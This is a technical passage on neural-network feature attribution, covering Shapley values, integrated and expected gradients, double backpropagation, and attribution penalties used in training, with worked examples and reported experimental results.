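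In an example from Deng and colleagues, a scene classifier scores "study room" as $3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, Taylor-1 gives 3 to the book and nothing to the desk or the lamp. Gradient times input gives 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9, although the output is 5. The Shapley values are 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. Deng and colleagues list gradient times input among the methods that distribute each term completely and exactly once, but here it counts the interaction term three times.

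Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on second-order polynomials and on small sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits, and found average errors below 3% for every method. They kept only the first two orders of the Taylor series and used noisy copies of the input as baselines, so the result is weaker evidence for baselines far from the input, such as a black image. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, and the researchers suggest studying smooth approximations of these networks. Harsanyi dividends avoid this problem because we can compute them for any function by running it on subsets of the features.

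Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a faithful attribution. It should explain almost all of the series, give no part of a term to features outside that term, and share out each term completely. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy all three, even though they divide $x_1x_2^2$ differently, so the principles can't be used to choose between them. Deng and colleagues say that satisfying the principles does not make an attribution ideal.

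### The gradient at the midpoint

For any quadratic function, a single gradient gives the exact Shapley values if we take it halfway between the baseline and the input. To prove this for a baseline of zero, write the function as

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i x_i+\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where $H$ is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives. The terms $a_ix_i$ and $\tfrac12H_{ii}x_i^2$ involve only feature $i$, which therefore receives all of both. Each pair of features $i$ and $j$ appears twice in the double sum and contributes $H_{ij}x_ix_j$ in total, and the Shapley value gives half of this to each partner. Adding up what feature $i$ receives gives

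$$\phi_i=a_ix_i+\tfrac12H_{ii}x_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}x_ix_j=x_i\Bigl(a_i+\sum_jH_{ij}\frac{x_j}{2}\Bigr).$$

The slope in feature $i$ at any point $z$ is $a_i+\sum_jH_{ij}z_j$, so the last bracket is the slope at $z=x/2$. Hence $\phi_i=x_i\,\partial_if(x/2)$. For another baseline $x'$, the same argument gives

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_i f\!\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}\right).$$

This is because in a random order, each partner arrives before feature $i$ half the time. The slope at the input includes the partners' full influence, the slope at the baseline includes none of it, and the slope at the midpoint includes half. For a quadratic function, the Shapley value is therefore also the average of gradient times input and Taylor-1. In the toy bird classifier, those two give $(4,5)$ and $(1,2)$, which average to $(2.5,3.5)$. For $3x_1+2x_1x_2$, the gradient at $(½,½)$ is $(4,1)$, as in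 the first table.

The same symmetry simplifies sampling. If we add the features to a quadratic model in any one order and then in the reverse order, the average of feature $i$'s two marginal contributions is its exact Shapley value, because every other feature comes before $i$ in exactly one of the two orders.

The identity fails once three factors are multiplied. For $x_1x_2^2$, the midpoint gives $(¼,½)$, which sums to ¾ of the output. In a product of ten features that all equal 1, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/10, but the midpoint gives each $1/2^9$, or 1/512.

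Saturation can also make the midpoint gradient uninformative. In most of the photographs that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dimmed, the probability was already flat at half brightness, so the gradient there would have been little more informative than at full brightness. But the midpoint gradient takes no more computation than gradient times input, and it removes most of the difference from the Shapley value where the model is close to quadratic between baseline and input.

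### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the whole line from baseline to input instead of one point on it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\partial_i f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, all the features move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. At each $\alpha$, the products $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_if$ add up to the rate at which the output is changing, so their integrals add up to the total change, $f(x)-f(x')$. A saturated feature still receives attribution, because the line also crosses the region where the feature affects the output. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the correct value.

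Integrated gradients are also a Shapley value of a different game, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974. In that game, each feature is cut into a huge number of thin slices, and the slices of all the features are added in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of each feature has been added, so the input moves almost exactly along the straight line from the baseline. The Aumann–Shapley value of a feature is the total contribution of its slices. In $x_1x_2^2$, a slice of $x_2$ contributes on average twice as much as a slice of $x_1$, which explains the ⅓ and ⅔. The ordinary Shapley value treats each feature as a single player that is either present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish $x_2^2$ from $x_2$.

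Ancona and colleagues point out that the theory assumes infinitely many players, each contributing a negligible amount. They consider it unclear how well this assumption fits a real model, which has a limited number of inputs that may each matter a great deal.

If a function has no interactions between features, integrated gradients match the Shapley value because each feature receives its own independent effect. They also match it for every quadratic function, since the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the input, so its average is the gradient at the midpoint. For other functions, the attributions still have the correct total, but they may divide an interaction differently from the Shapley value.

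In ReLU networks without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores as gradient times input. This is because $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$ for positive $k$, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. For $\mathrm{relu}(a-b)$ at $a=2$ and $b=1$, both methods give $(2,-1)$, whereas the Shapley values are $(1.5,-0.5)$.

Ancona and colleagues measured how far several attribution methods were from exact Shapley values in a network trained to rate the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. They computed the exact values for 100 test examples, which took 262,144 network runs per example. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were less accurate than the paper's own approximation, which passes the mean and variance of random groups of features through the network. Ancona and colleagues describe backpropagation methods in general as fast but coarse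 approximations of the Shapley value.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients still depend on one baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid this by averaging over baselines from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\Bigl[(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_i f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

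To estimate expected gradients, we draw a training example $x'$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at random, and take one gradient at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over the data.

Writing the average as an expectation makes the method practical for training. Erion and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradients per integrated-gradients attribution, and averaging over many baselines would multiply that number. They found that one random draw per training step was enough, because the sampling errors average out over many steps.

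Expected gradients remove the need to choose a single baseline, but they divide interactions the same way integrated gradients do. For quadratic functions, this division matches the Shapley value's, so expected gradients equal the average of the Shapley values over all the baselines. For these functions, setting $\alpha$ to ½ every time would give the same result with less random variation.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients and the plain gradient on 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data. Expected gradients came first on 17 of the measures, usually by a small margin. On one of those 17, expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, the plain gradient 0.096 and a random ranking 0.033. The plain gradient's poor result doesn't apply to gradient times input, which measures something different. Erion and colleagues also used expected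 gradients in attribution penalties for images, gene expression and medical records.

### What the Shapley value itself depends on

The Shapley value depends on how absent features are filled in. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions. The baseline version gives absent features fixed values, the conditional version draws them from data that match the features still present, and the marginal version draws them from the data without regard to the features present. For a linear model, the marginal version gives the same result as a baseline at the data average. When the features are independent, it gives the same result as the conditional version.

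When features are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier's score is the body $b$, and the water $w$ has no weight. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and consider a picture with $b=w=1$. We expect a score of 1 if we know only the body, and 0.9 if we know only the water, because water usually comes with a waterbird. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.55 for the body and 0.45 for the water. Gradient times input and the baseline version, with the average as the baseline, both give 1 to the body and 0 to the water.

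Using the conditional Shapley value in training would cause a serious problem. If a classifier puts weight $\theta_w$ on the water and a weight of 1 on the body, the water's conditional Shapley value is $0.55\,\theta_w+0.45$. For a classifier that ignores the water ($\theta_w=0$), a penalty that drove this value to zero would move $\theta_w$ to about −0.82 and make the classifier depend on the water.

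Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with four correlated features, one of which was noise absent from the target's formula. At a correlation of 0.9, all four had equally large pure effects under the conditional definition. Their deletion effects were small because the other three could largely replace the deleted one. The baseline version did not change with the correlation.

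The conditional version describes what the features reveal about the output, including indirectly, through other features. The baseline version describes what the model computes from each feature, which is closer to what an attribution penalty is meant to change. But the baseline version runs the model on unnatural inputs, such as a bird with its background blacked out. The marginal version has a similar problem because it combines parts of different examples. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that this takes the model into regions with little or no data.

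The choice of baseline also decides how much of the output counts as an interaction. For $3x_1+2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the Shapley values are $(4,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, $(2.25,0.75)$ with $(½,½)$, and $(5,0)$ with $(0,1)$. In the last case, $x_2$ already equals 1 in the baseline, so the product term counts as part of the independent effect of $x_1$. Being closer to a Shapley value is therefore an advantage only if its baseline suits the question. Some impossibility theorems about attributions also apply to Shapley values.

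### Networks that compute their own Shapley values

Another way to have Shapley values available during training is to design the network around them. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, build networks from small modules that each read only a few inputs, usually two to four. A module with two inputs runs its own small function $g$ on all four combinations of present and absent inputs. It then outputs both Shapley values, the first of which is

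$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,x_2)-g(r_1,x_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,r_2)-g(r_1,r_2)\bigr],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the baseline values. The forward pass that makes the prediction also produces the attributions, and a training loss can use them like any other activation.

In a shallow network of this kind, the prediction is the sum of the module outputs. By linearity, a feature's exact Shapley value for the whole network is therefore the sum of its Shapley values from the modules. But the network cannot represent an interaction among five features, because each module takes at most four.

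The deep version stacks such layers, which allows larger interactions. Its attributions still add up to the output, and a feature at its baseline value still gets zero. But the attributions are no longer exact Shapley values, because Shapley values have no chain rule, as Ancona and colleagues also note. For example, we can compute $x_1^2x_2$ in two steps, first $h=x_1x_2$ and then $h\,x_1$. At $(1,1)$, the second step gives ½ to $h$ and ½ to $x_1$, and the first step splits the share of $h$ equally. This leaves $x_1$ with ¾ and $x_2$ with ¼, while the Shapley values of the whole function are ½ and ½.

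In experiments, the shallow version of these networks produced attributions that matched the exact values almost perfectly. The deep version's average error was about 0.005 on synthetic data, 0.017 on a breast-cancer dataset and 0.050 on a dataset of yeast proteins. The networks needed roughly four times the computation of an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the deep version reached 82.1% accuracy, while a comparable convolutional network reached 80.0% and the best model of the time reached 99.7%.

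Wang and colleagues also penalised the absolute Shapley values during training to make the deep network rely on fewer features. On the breast-cancer data, this raised their measure of sparsity from 0.209 to 0.841 and left accuracy at 96.0%. On the yeast data, sparsity rose only from 0.003 to 0.004. These results show that networks can be trained directly on values close to the Shapley values, but only with a special architecture, and the experiments covered small tabular datasets and small images.

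### Training examples as players

First-order estimates can be very close to Shapley values when the change is small. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure how much each training example contributes to a model. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats the examples in one training batch as the players. The value $v(S)$ of a group of examples $S$ is how far the loss on a separate validation example would fall if only that group took part in the training step.

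Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $z$ with respect to the weights, $g_{\text{val}}$ the same gradient for the validation example, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the group $S$ moves the weights by $-\eta\sum_{z\in S}g_z$. To first order, the validation loss then falls by

$$v(S)\approx\eta\sum_{z\in S} g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z .$$

This is a sum over the examples with no interactions, so the Shapley value of $z$ is its term in the sum, $\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z$. An example gets a high value if its gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient. By linearity, an example's value for the whole training run is the sum of its values over all the steps.

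The second-order version adds the curvature of the validation loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives $H$:

$$\phi_z\approx\eta\,g_z\cdot\Bigl(g_{\text{val}}-\frac{\eta}{2}\,H\sum_{j}g_j\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the whole batch. This is the midpoint identity again, because to this order the bracket is the validation gradient halfway through the training step. The extra term captures redundancy. If a batch contains many near-copies of an example, each copy typically gets less credit.

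Wang, Mittal and colleagues checked the approximations on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They drew 20 random groups from a batch, compared the predicted change in loss with the actual one, and left out the 20% of cases that were outliers.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | below 5% | below 2% |
| $10^{-4}$ | below 10% | below 4% |

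In theory, the error should shrink with the learning rate. They attribute the opposite pattern to numerical errors, which are large relative to the very small change in loss at the lower rate. The figures describe the error in predicting $v(S)$, not the error in the Shapley values themselves. The values are also approximations because the formulas assume plain gradient descent, while the model trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

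The approximation's accuracy depends on the size of the change. The learning rate keeps each change in the weights small, whereas deleting a pixel or a word from an input is usually a large change. The low errors for In-Run Data Shapley are therefore no evidence that gradient times input is close to the Shapley value of an input feature.

The first-order version adds almost nothing to the training time, and the second-order version roughly doubles it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the values to select training data and did not put them in the loss. About 16% of the texts in their training set had negative second-order values. After they removed those texts and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

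## Computing an attribution inside a training step

An attribution penalty is a term in the training loss that depends on the model's attributions. The optimiser uses the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights. Gradient times input already contains a derivative, so the training step has to differentiate twice, which is called double backpropagation. This takes only a few extra lines of code in current software, but small choices in those lines determine which parts of the model the penalty can change.

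### The order of operations

The pseudocode below penalises the attributions of features at an internal layer. An encoder turns the input `x` into activations `z`, and a readout turns `z` into class logits.

```
z = encoder(x)                              # forward pass
logits = readout(z)
s = logit of the correct class, one per example
g = gradient(sum(s), z, keep_graph=True)    # first backward pass
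attribution = g * (z - baseline)
penalty = mean(mask * attribution**2)
loss = task_loss(logits, y) + strength * penalty
weights -= rate * gradient(loss, weights)   # second backward pass
```

The forward pass records every operation in a graph. The first backward pass runs from the scores to the activations and gives the slope for every feature. We can sum the scores over the batch if each score depends only on its own example, because the gradient of the sum then contains each example's own gradient. Batch normalisation violates this condition. The mask is 1 for features that the model should not use and 0 for all others. To penalise pixels instead, we take the gradient with respect to `x`.

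Software normally returns gradients as plain numbers and discards the graph. The option `keep_graph`, which PyTorch calls `create_graph`, makes it record the backward pass as well. The recording is needed because the multiplications that produce `g` involve the weights. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the forward pass and the recorded backward pass as a single network of twice the depth. Double backpropagation is then ordinary backpropagation through this network.

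### A worked example

Consider a single ReLU with two inputs,

$$s=\mathrm{relu}(a_1z_1+a_2z_2),\qquad a=(1,2),\quad z=(1,3),$$

and suppose that the model should not use $z_2$. The baseline is zero.

In the forward pass, the weighted sum is $1+6=7$. This is positive, so the ReLU is on and $s=7$. The first backward pass computes the slope of $s$ in $z_2$, which is the weight $a_2$ times the ReLU's own slope, or gate, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The slope in $z_2$ is therefore $2\times1=2$, the attribution is $2\times3=6$, and the penalty is $6^2=36$.

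The second backward pass starts from the penalty, whose derivative with respect to the attribution is $2\times6=12$. The attribution is the product of the feature $z_2$ and the slope, so $z_2$ receives a gradient of $12\times2=24$ and the slope receives $12\times3=36$. The slope is the gate times $a_2$, so $a_2$ receives $36\times1=36$ and the gate receives $36\times2=72$. The gate passes none of this back to the weighted sum, because a small change in the sum leaves the gate at 1.

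So the penalty's derivative is 36 with respect to $a_2$ and 24 with respect to $z_2$, and training can shrink the weight or the feature. If $z_2$ is a pixel, its value is part of the data and only the weight can move. If it is an internal activation, the encoder's weights can also change to make it smaller. Variants of the penalty divide the signal differently:

| Penalty | Value | Derivative for $a_2$ | Derivative for $z_2$ |
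|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, $(a_2z_2)^2$ | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| The same, with a stop-gradient on $z_2$ | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| The same, without keeping the graph | 36 | 0 | 24 |
| Gradient alone, $a_2^2$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A stop-gradient passes a value on unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Applied to the activation factor $z_2$, it makes that factor a constant, so the penalty changes only the weight. The penalty is then a gradient penalty in which each example counts in proportion to $z_2^2$. Without the stop-gradient, training can also lower the penalty by making the encoder erase the concept. Fel and colleagues note that a stop-gradient makes the choice between these two outcomes explicit. If the readout is curved, its slope also depends on $z$, so some gradient still reaches the encoder through the slope. Computing the penalty from a second run of the readout on a constant copy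 of $z$ blocks this gradient too.

The third row of the table shows an easy programming mistake. Without the recorded graph, the slope is a constant, so training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the feature. If the inputs are pixels, the penalty has no effect, although its value still appears in the training log.

The bare gradient penalty changes only the weight, but its value depends on the scale of the activations. If the encoder multiplies $z_2$ by 10 and the readout divides $a_2$ by 10, the output stays the same, but the penalty falls from 4 to 0.04. The gradient-times-input penalty stays at 36. Normalising the activations limits this kind of rescaling.

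When the ReLU is off, all these penalties and their derivatives are zero, so they do nothing to reduce the output's dependence on a feature. For example, with $z=(1,-3)$, the weighted sum is $-5$ and the output is 0. Setting $z_2$ to zero would raise both to 1, so $z_2$ keeps the unit off.

### Why the Hessian is never formed

A Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives. The penalty $P$ depends on the weights $\theta$ partly through the slopes $g_i=\partial s/\partial z_i$, and this part of its derivative is

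$$\sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial g_i}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

Each $\partial g_i/\partial\theta$ is a row of second derivatives, one for every weight. A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 colour values and ResNet-50 has roughly 25.6 million weights, so the full matrix would have about 3.9 trillion entries and take up 15 terabytes.

The training step needs only a weighted sum of the rows. If we write $v_i=\partial P/\partial g_i$ and hold these values fixed, the sum equals

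$$\nabla_\theta\Bigl(\sum_i v_i\,g_i\Bigr),$$

the gradient of a single number, which one backward pass can compute. In the worked example, $v_2=36$ and $g_2=a_2$, so the number is $36\,a_2$ and its derivative with respect to $a_2$ is 36, as before.

### One direction at a time

If the penalty concerns a single direction $v$, such as one of the concept directions of Fel and colleagues, the step doesn't need the extra backward pass. The quantity $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along $v$. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate together with the score by carrying a rate of change alongside each intermediate value. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns a rate $\dot z$ into $W\dot z$, and a ReLU multiplies the rate by its gate.

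In the worked example, moving in the direction $(0,1)$ changes the two features at rates of 0 and 1. The weighted sum then changes at a rate of $0\times1+1\times2=2$. The open gate leaves that rate unchanged, so it matches the slope we found earlier. Computing these rates adds roughly one forward pass through the readout. The usual backward pass then differentiates the task loss and the penalty together.

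A backward pass is better for thousands of features because it gives all their slopes at once. A compromise is to move all the penalised features together, each feature $i$ at a rate of $+x_i$ or $-x_i$, chosen at random. On average, the square of the resulting derivative equals the sum of the squared gradient-times-input scores. In the toy bird classifier, the scores are 4 and 5, whose squares add up to 41. Random signs give $(4+5)^2=81$ or $(4-5)^2=1$, which average to 41 but are very noisy.

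A finite difference approximates the derivative as $[s(z+hv)-s(z)]/h$ for a small $h$, which also takes one more forward pass. If $v$ lies along a single feature's axis and the step reaches that feature's baseline, the numerator is the negative of the deletion effect.

### ReLU gates, biases and jumps

A small change in a weight almost never switches a ReLU on or off, so the derivative of its gate is zero almost everywhere. Etmann works out what this means for penalties on the slope of a logit. The penalty's signal to the weights comes entirely through the recorded backward pass, and the biases get a derivative of exactly zero. (If the penalty uses gradient times input at an internal layer, the encoder's biases still get a signal through the activation factor.)

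Adding a bias $b$ to the worked example shows what the derivative misses:

$$s=\mathrm{relu}(a_1z_1+a_2z_2+b).$$

The penalty on $z_2$ is 36 for every $b$ above $-7$ and 0 for every $b$ below it. Lowering the bias far enough would remove the whole penalty, but the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump. The penalty on $a_1$ behaves the same way, with its jump at $-6$. The loss surface consists of smooth pieces with steps between them, and the gradient at any point depends only on the piece containing that point.

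Etmann examined these jumps in a network with 61 parameters that he had fitted to a sine curve. For a single input, the slope was piecewise linear in one weight and piecewise constant in one bias, with abrupt jumps. When he averaged the penalty over a batch of 256 inputs, the surface was almost smooth. The batch has more jumps, but each is 1/256 as large and they occur in different places. In his view, this explains why such penalties work in practice despite the jumps.

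Averaging the penalty over examples makes training more stable but doesn't restore the missing gradient for $b$. If each of 256 examples has its own threshold for $b$, the average penalty falls in small jumps as $b$ decreases, roughly following a slope. Backpropagation still returns zero for $b$ because the penalty is constant between jumps.

Smooth activation functions restore the signal that a ReLU's gate blocks. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, looks like a rounded ReLU, and its gate rises gradually from 0 to 1. The gate's derivative is 0.25 at $u=0$ and about 0.0009 at $u=7$. In the worked example, the signal of 72 that stopped at the ReLU's gate would pass on about 0.07 to the weighted sum. The extra signal is therefore substantial only for units close to their threshold.

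Changing the activation function can lower accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested smoother activations on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. ResNet-50 trained with these activations from the start reached 75% accuracy, against 77% with ReLUs, a difference within the variation between runs. A vision transformer reached 63%, against 67%. Replacing the ReLUs after training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which is also smooth, so the missing gate derivatives are rarely a problem for them.

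### The gradient of the loss or of a logit

The original double backpropagation penalised the gradient of the loss. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* ranks this among the two most promising of several gradient penalties for classification, but the criterion was accuracy. As a way to control what a model relies on, it has a serious weakness. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss $\mathcal L$, the chain rule gives

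$$\nabla_x \mathcal L=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ is its predicted probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Etmann derives the same factor, the prediction minus the label. When a model fits an example exactly, every factor is zero, whatever the logits depend on. A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water fits most of the Waterbirds training set, so the penalty would almost vanish on the very pictures where the shortcut works.

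The toy classifier's score of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. The water's gradient times input is 5 for the logit, which gives a squared penalty of 25. For the loss, the squared penalty is about 0.00015, smaller by a factor of more than 160,000. A larger penalty coefficient could compensate for this at one level of confidence, but the confidence changes during training.

Penalizing the loss gradient also rewards overconfidence. If we double all three weights, the score rises to 12 and the squared penalty falls by a further factor of about 40,000. The task loss falls too, even though the model relies on the water exactly as much as before, relative to the bird.

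A logit penalty has the opposite side effect, because it rewards smaller weights. Halving the weights cuts the penalty from 25 to 6.25, again without changing the balance between bird and water, but it also raises the task loss from about 0.002 to 0.05.

Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiate log-probabilities instead of logits and point out that this gives nonzero second derivatives even in ReLU networks. It also gives the biases a training signal, as Etmann found for loss gradients. However, the log-probability of the correct class is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so its gradient vanishes on fitted examples too. Summing the log-probabilities of all classes avoids this. With two classes, the sum's derivative with respect to the score is $1-2p$, or about $-0.995$ for the toy picture.

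### Networks without biases

Gradient times input needs only one gradient per example, but in ordinary networks it can differ greatly from integrated gradients. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* measured the average relative difference between the two on ImageNet, then retrained the same networks without bias terms.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference, without |
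|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The theory predicts exact agreement without biases, and the small differences come from approximating the integral numerically. The loss of accuracy is small for AlexNet and VGG16, but ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more top-5 errors, which some users would consider more than marginal. The ResNet-50 in this experiment was also a variant without normalisation layers.

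*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* also tested the method in training, on a health survey with 118 features. The models learned from only 100 examples to predict who would be alive ten years later, and a penalty favored attributions concentrated on a few features. Averaged over 200 random training sets, bias-free networks trained with gradient times input predicted better than networks trained with the other methods that use a single gradient. Expected gradients, which average over baselines drawn from the data, needed about 32 baselines to match them and did slightly better with more. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength for one baseline and reused it for larger numbers, so the comparison may understate how well expected gradients can perform.

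They measured the cost of the two methods while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with two images per batch on one A100 graphics processor.

| Attribution in the penalty | Time per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, no biases | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |
| Expected gradients, 32 baselines | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |

Expected gradients took about 130 times as long and used 3.5 times as much memory. Using 32 baselines should multiply the gradient computation by about 32, so the remaining factor of four probably comes from the implementation or the very small batch.

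Removing the biases also removes the parameters that a logit penalty can't adjust, but it doesn't remove the jumps. The ReLU in the original worked example has no bias, and its penalty still jumps when the unit switches off.

### Estimates from a single sample

Expected gradients take much less computation with one baseline per example. Erion and colleagues report that this adds only one gradient call per training step. They avoid loading extra data by shifting the batch, so that each example serves as the baseline for another. They cite a report that integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower, even with backpropagation through only part of the network.

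Sampling errors in the attribution average out over many training steps, but squaring each sample introduces a bias that does not. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ with a baseline of zero, the gradient at a random point on the line from baseline to input gives an attribution of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, which is correct, but the average square is 2 rather than 1. A squared penalty on single samples therefore also penalises the variance of the estimate. Multiplying two independent estimates instead of squaring one would remove this bias but require a second gradient.

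### What a training step costs

Etmann counts the linear operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, that carry signals between layers. An ordinary training step for a network with $L$ layers takes $2L-1$ of them, $L$ forwards and $L-1$ backwards. Double backpropagation on the loss gradient takes $4L-1$, so a 50-layer network needs 199 operations instead of 99.

For other penalties, his general count is $5L-2$, or 248 operations for a 50-layer network, because he sends the task loss and the penalty back through the original network separately. Software that differentiates their sum, as in the pseudocode above, sends them back together and needs $4L-1$ operations. If the penalty applies to an internal layer with $K$ layers above it, the count falls to $2L-1+2K$. With a penalty five layers from the end of a 50-layer network, a training step takes 109 operations, 10% more than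 ordinary training.

Penalising the slopes of every class logit takes much more computation, since each class needs its own passes. With 50 layers and ten classes, the penalty alone takes 1,540 operations. Etmann shows that ReLU networks can share one of the passes between classes, which reduces the count to 1,099.

Training is slower in practice than these counts imply. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with an explicit input-gradient penalty was about four times slower than standard training, for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on an A100. Memory traffic, which the counts leave out, may explain part of the difference.

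Finite differences can replace double backpropagation and reduce computation. The method in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) finds the direction of the input gradient, takes a small step in that direction, and uses the change in the loss to estimate the gradient's length. This requires two ordinary backpropagation passes, which the paper describes as considerably more efficient than double backpropagation for large networks. The estimate covers the gradient's overall length, so penalizing only selected features means restricting the direction to those features.

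The most detailed timings come from penalties on the gradient with respect to the weights, which raise the same computational problem. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) puts the time for finite differences at about double that of ordinary gradient descent and finds them much faster than double backpropagation. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) compares three methods on CIFAR-10, using eight graphics processors:

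| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Finite differences, step in one direction | 3 h 14 min |
| Finite differences, steps in both directions | 4 h 27 min |
| Automatic differentiation | 8 h 40 min |

In a preliminary test, accuracy was 94.20% with one-directional differences and 94.34% with automatic differentiation, so the less compute-intensive approximation made little difference.

### Attention and second derivatives

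In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other token, so for 32,768 tokens the table of comparisons has about a billion entries per attention head. Fast kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, compute this table in small tiles and never store all of it. The standard ones include a hand-written first derivative but no second derivative. A training step with an attribution penalty needs the second derivative, so it has to use plain attention, which stores the full table.

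Newer kernels fill this gap. *FlashBoB* (2026) keeps PyTorch's fast forward pass and first backward pass and adds its own kernel, which computes the second derivative exactly and also works tile by tile. It follows an earlier kernel, FlashBack. The experiments concern second-order optimisation, which uses curvature, but attribution penalties need the same derivative of attention.

With such a kernel, attention is no longer the main constraint on memory. At 32,768 tokens, *FlashBoB* used 6,744 MiB for an isolated attention layer. A complete second-order step for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small used 128,392 MiB, mostly for activations outside attention. Penalising a late layer reduces that memory too, because the software has to record the first backward pass only for the layers above it.

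## Penalties on the attributions of input features

To train on attributions, we add a function of them to the task loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta,X)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the task loss, $\Phi(\theta,X)$ contains one attribution for every feature of every training example, $\Omega$ maps these attributions to a single number, and $\lambda$ weights that number. Erion and colleagues call the added term an attribution prior because it amounts to assuming in advance that a model with attributions $\Phi$ has probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda\Omega(\Phi)}$.

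A linear version of the toy bird classifier shows how the extra term settles a question that the labels leave open. Let the score be $\theta_1b+\theta_2w$, and suppose that every waterbird picture has $b=w=1$ and a target score of 1. The labels then fix only the sum of the two weights. We add $\lambda\theta_2^2$, a squared penalty on the water's gradient times input, and ordinary weight decay $\mu(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. Minimising the total with a squared-error loss gives

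$$\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}=\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

Without the attribution penalty, the two inputs get equal weights. With $\lambda=9\mu$, the water gets a tenth of the body's weight.

Researchers have tried several forms of $\Omega$. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have attributions of 3, 4, 2 and 1, and the bird covers the first two.

| Aim | Penalty | Value | Value if all attributions halve |
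|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the bird | Sum of squares outside it | 5 | 1.25 |
| Match a mask | Average distance between the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and the attributions divided by their maximum | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Most of the total inside the bird | Minus the share inside it | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Smoothness | Sum of absolute differences between neighbours | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement between related features (here the first and third) | Squared difference | 1 | 0.25 |
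| Sparsity | Minus twice the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A model can lower three of these penalties by shrinking all its attributions together, which need not change any prediction, so Erion and colleagues divide the attributions by their standard deviation before measuring smoothness. The choice of $\Phi$ also matters. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as a baseline, and a penalty trains those assumptions into the model.

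### Gradients at marked features

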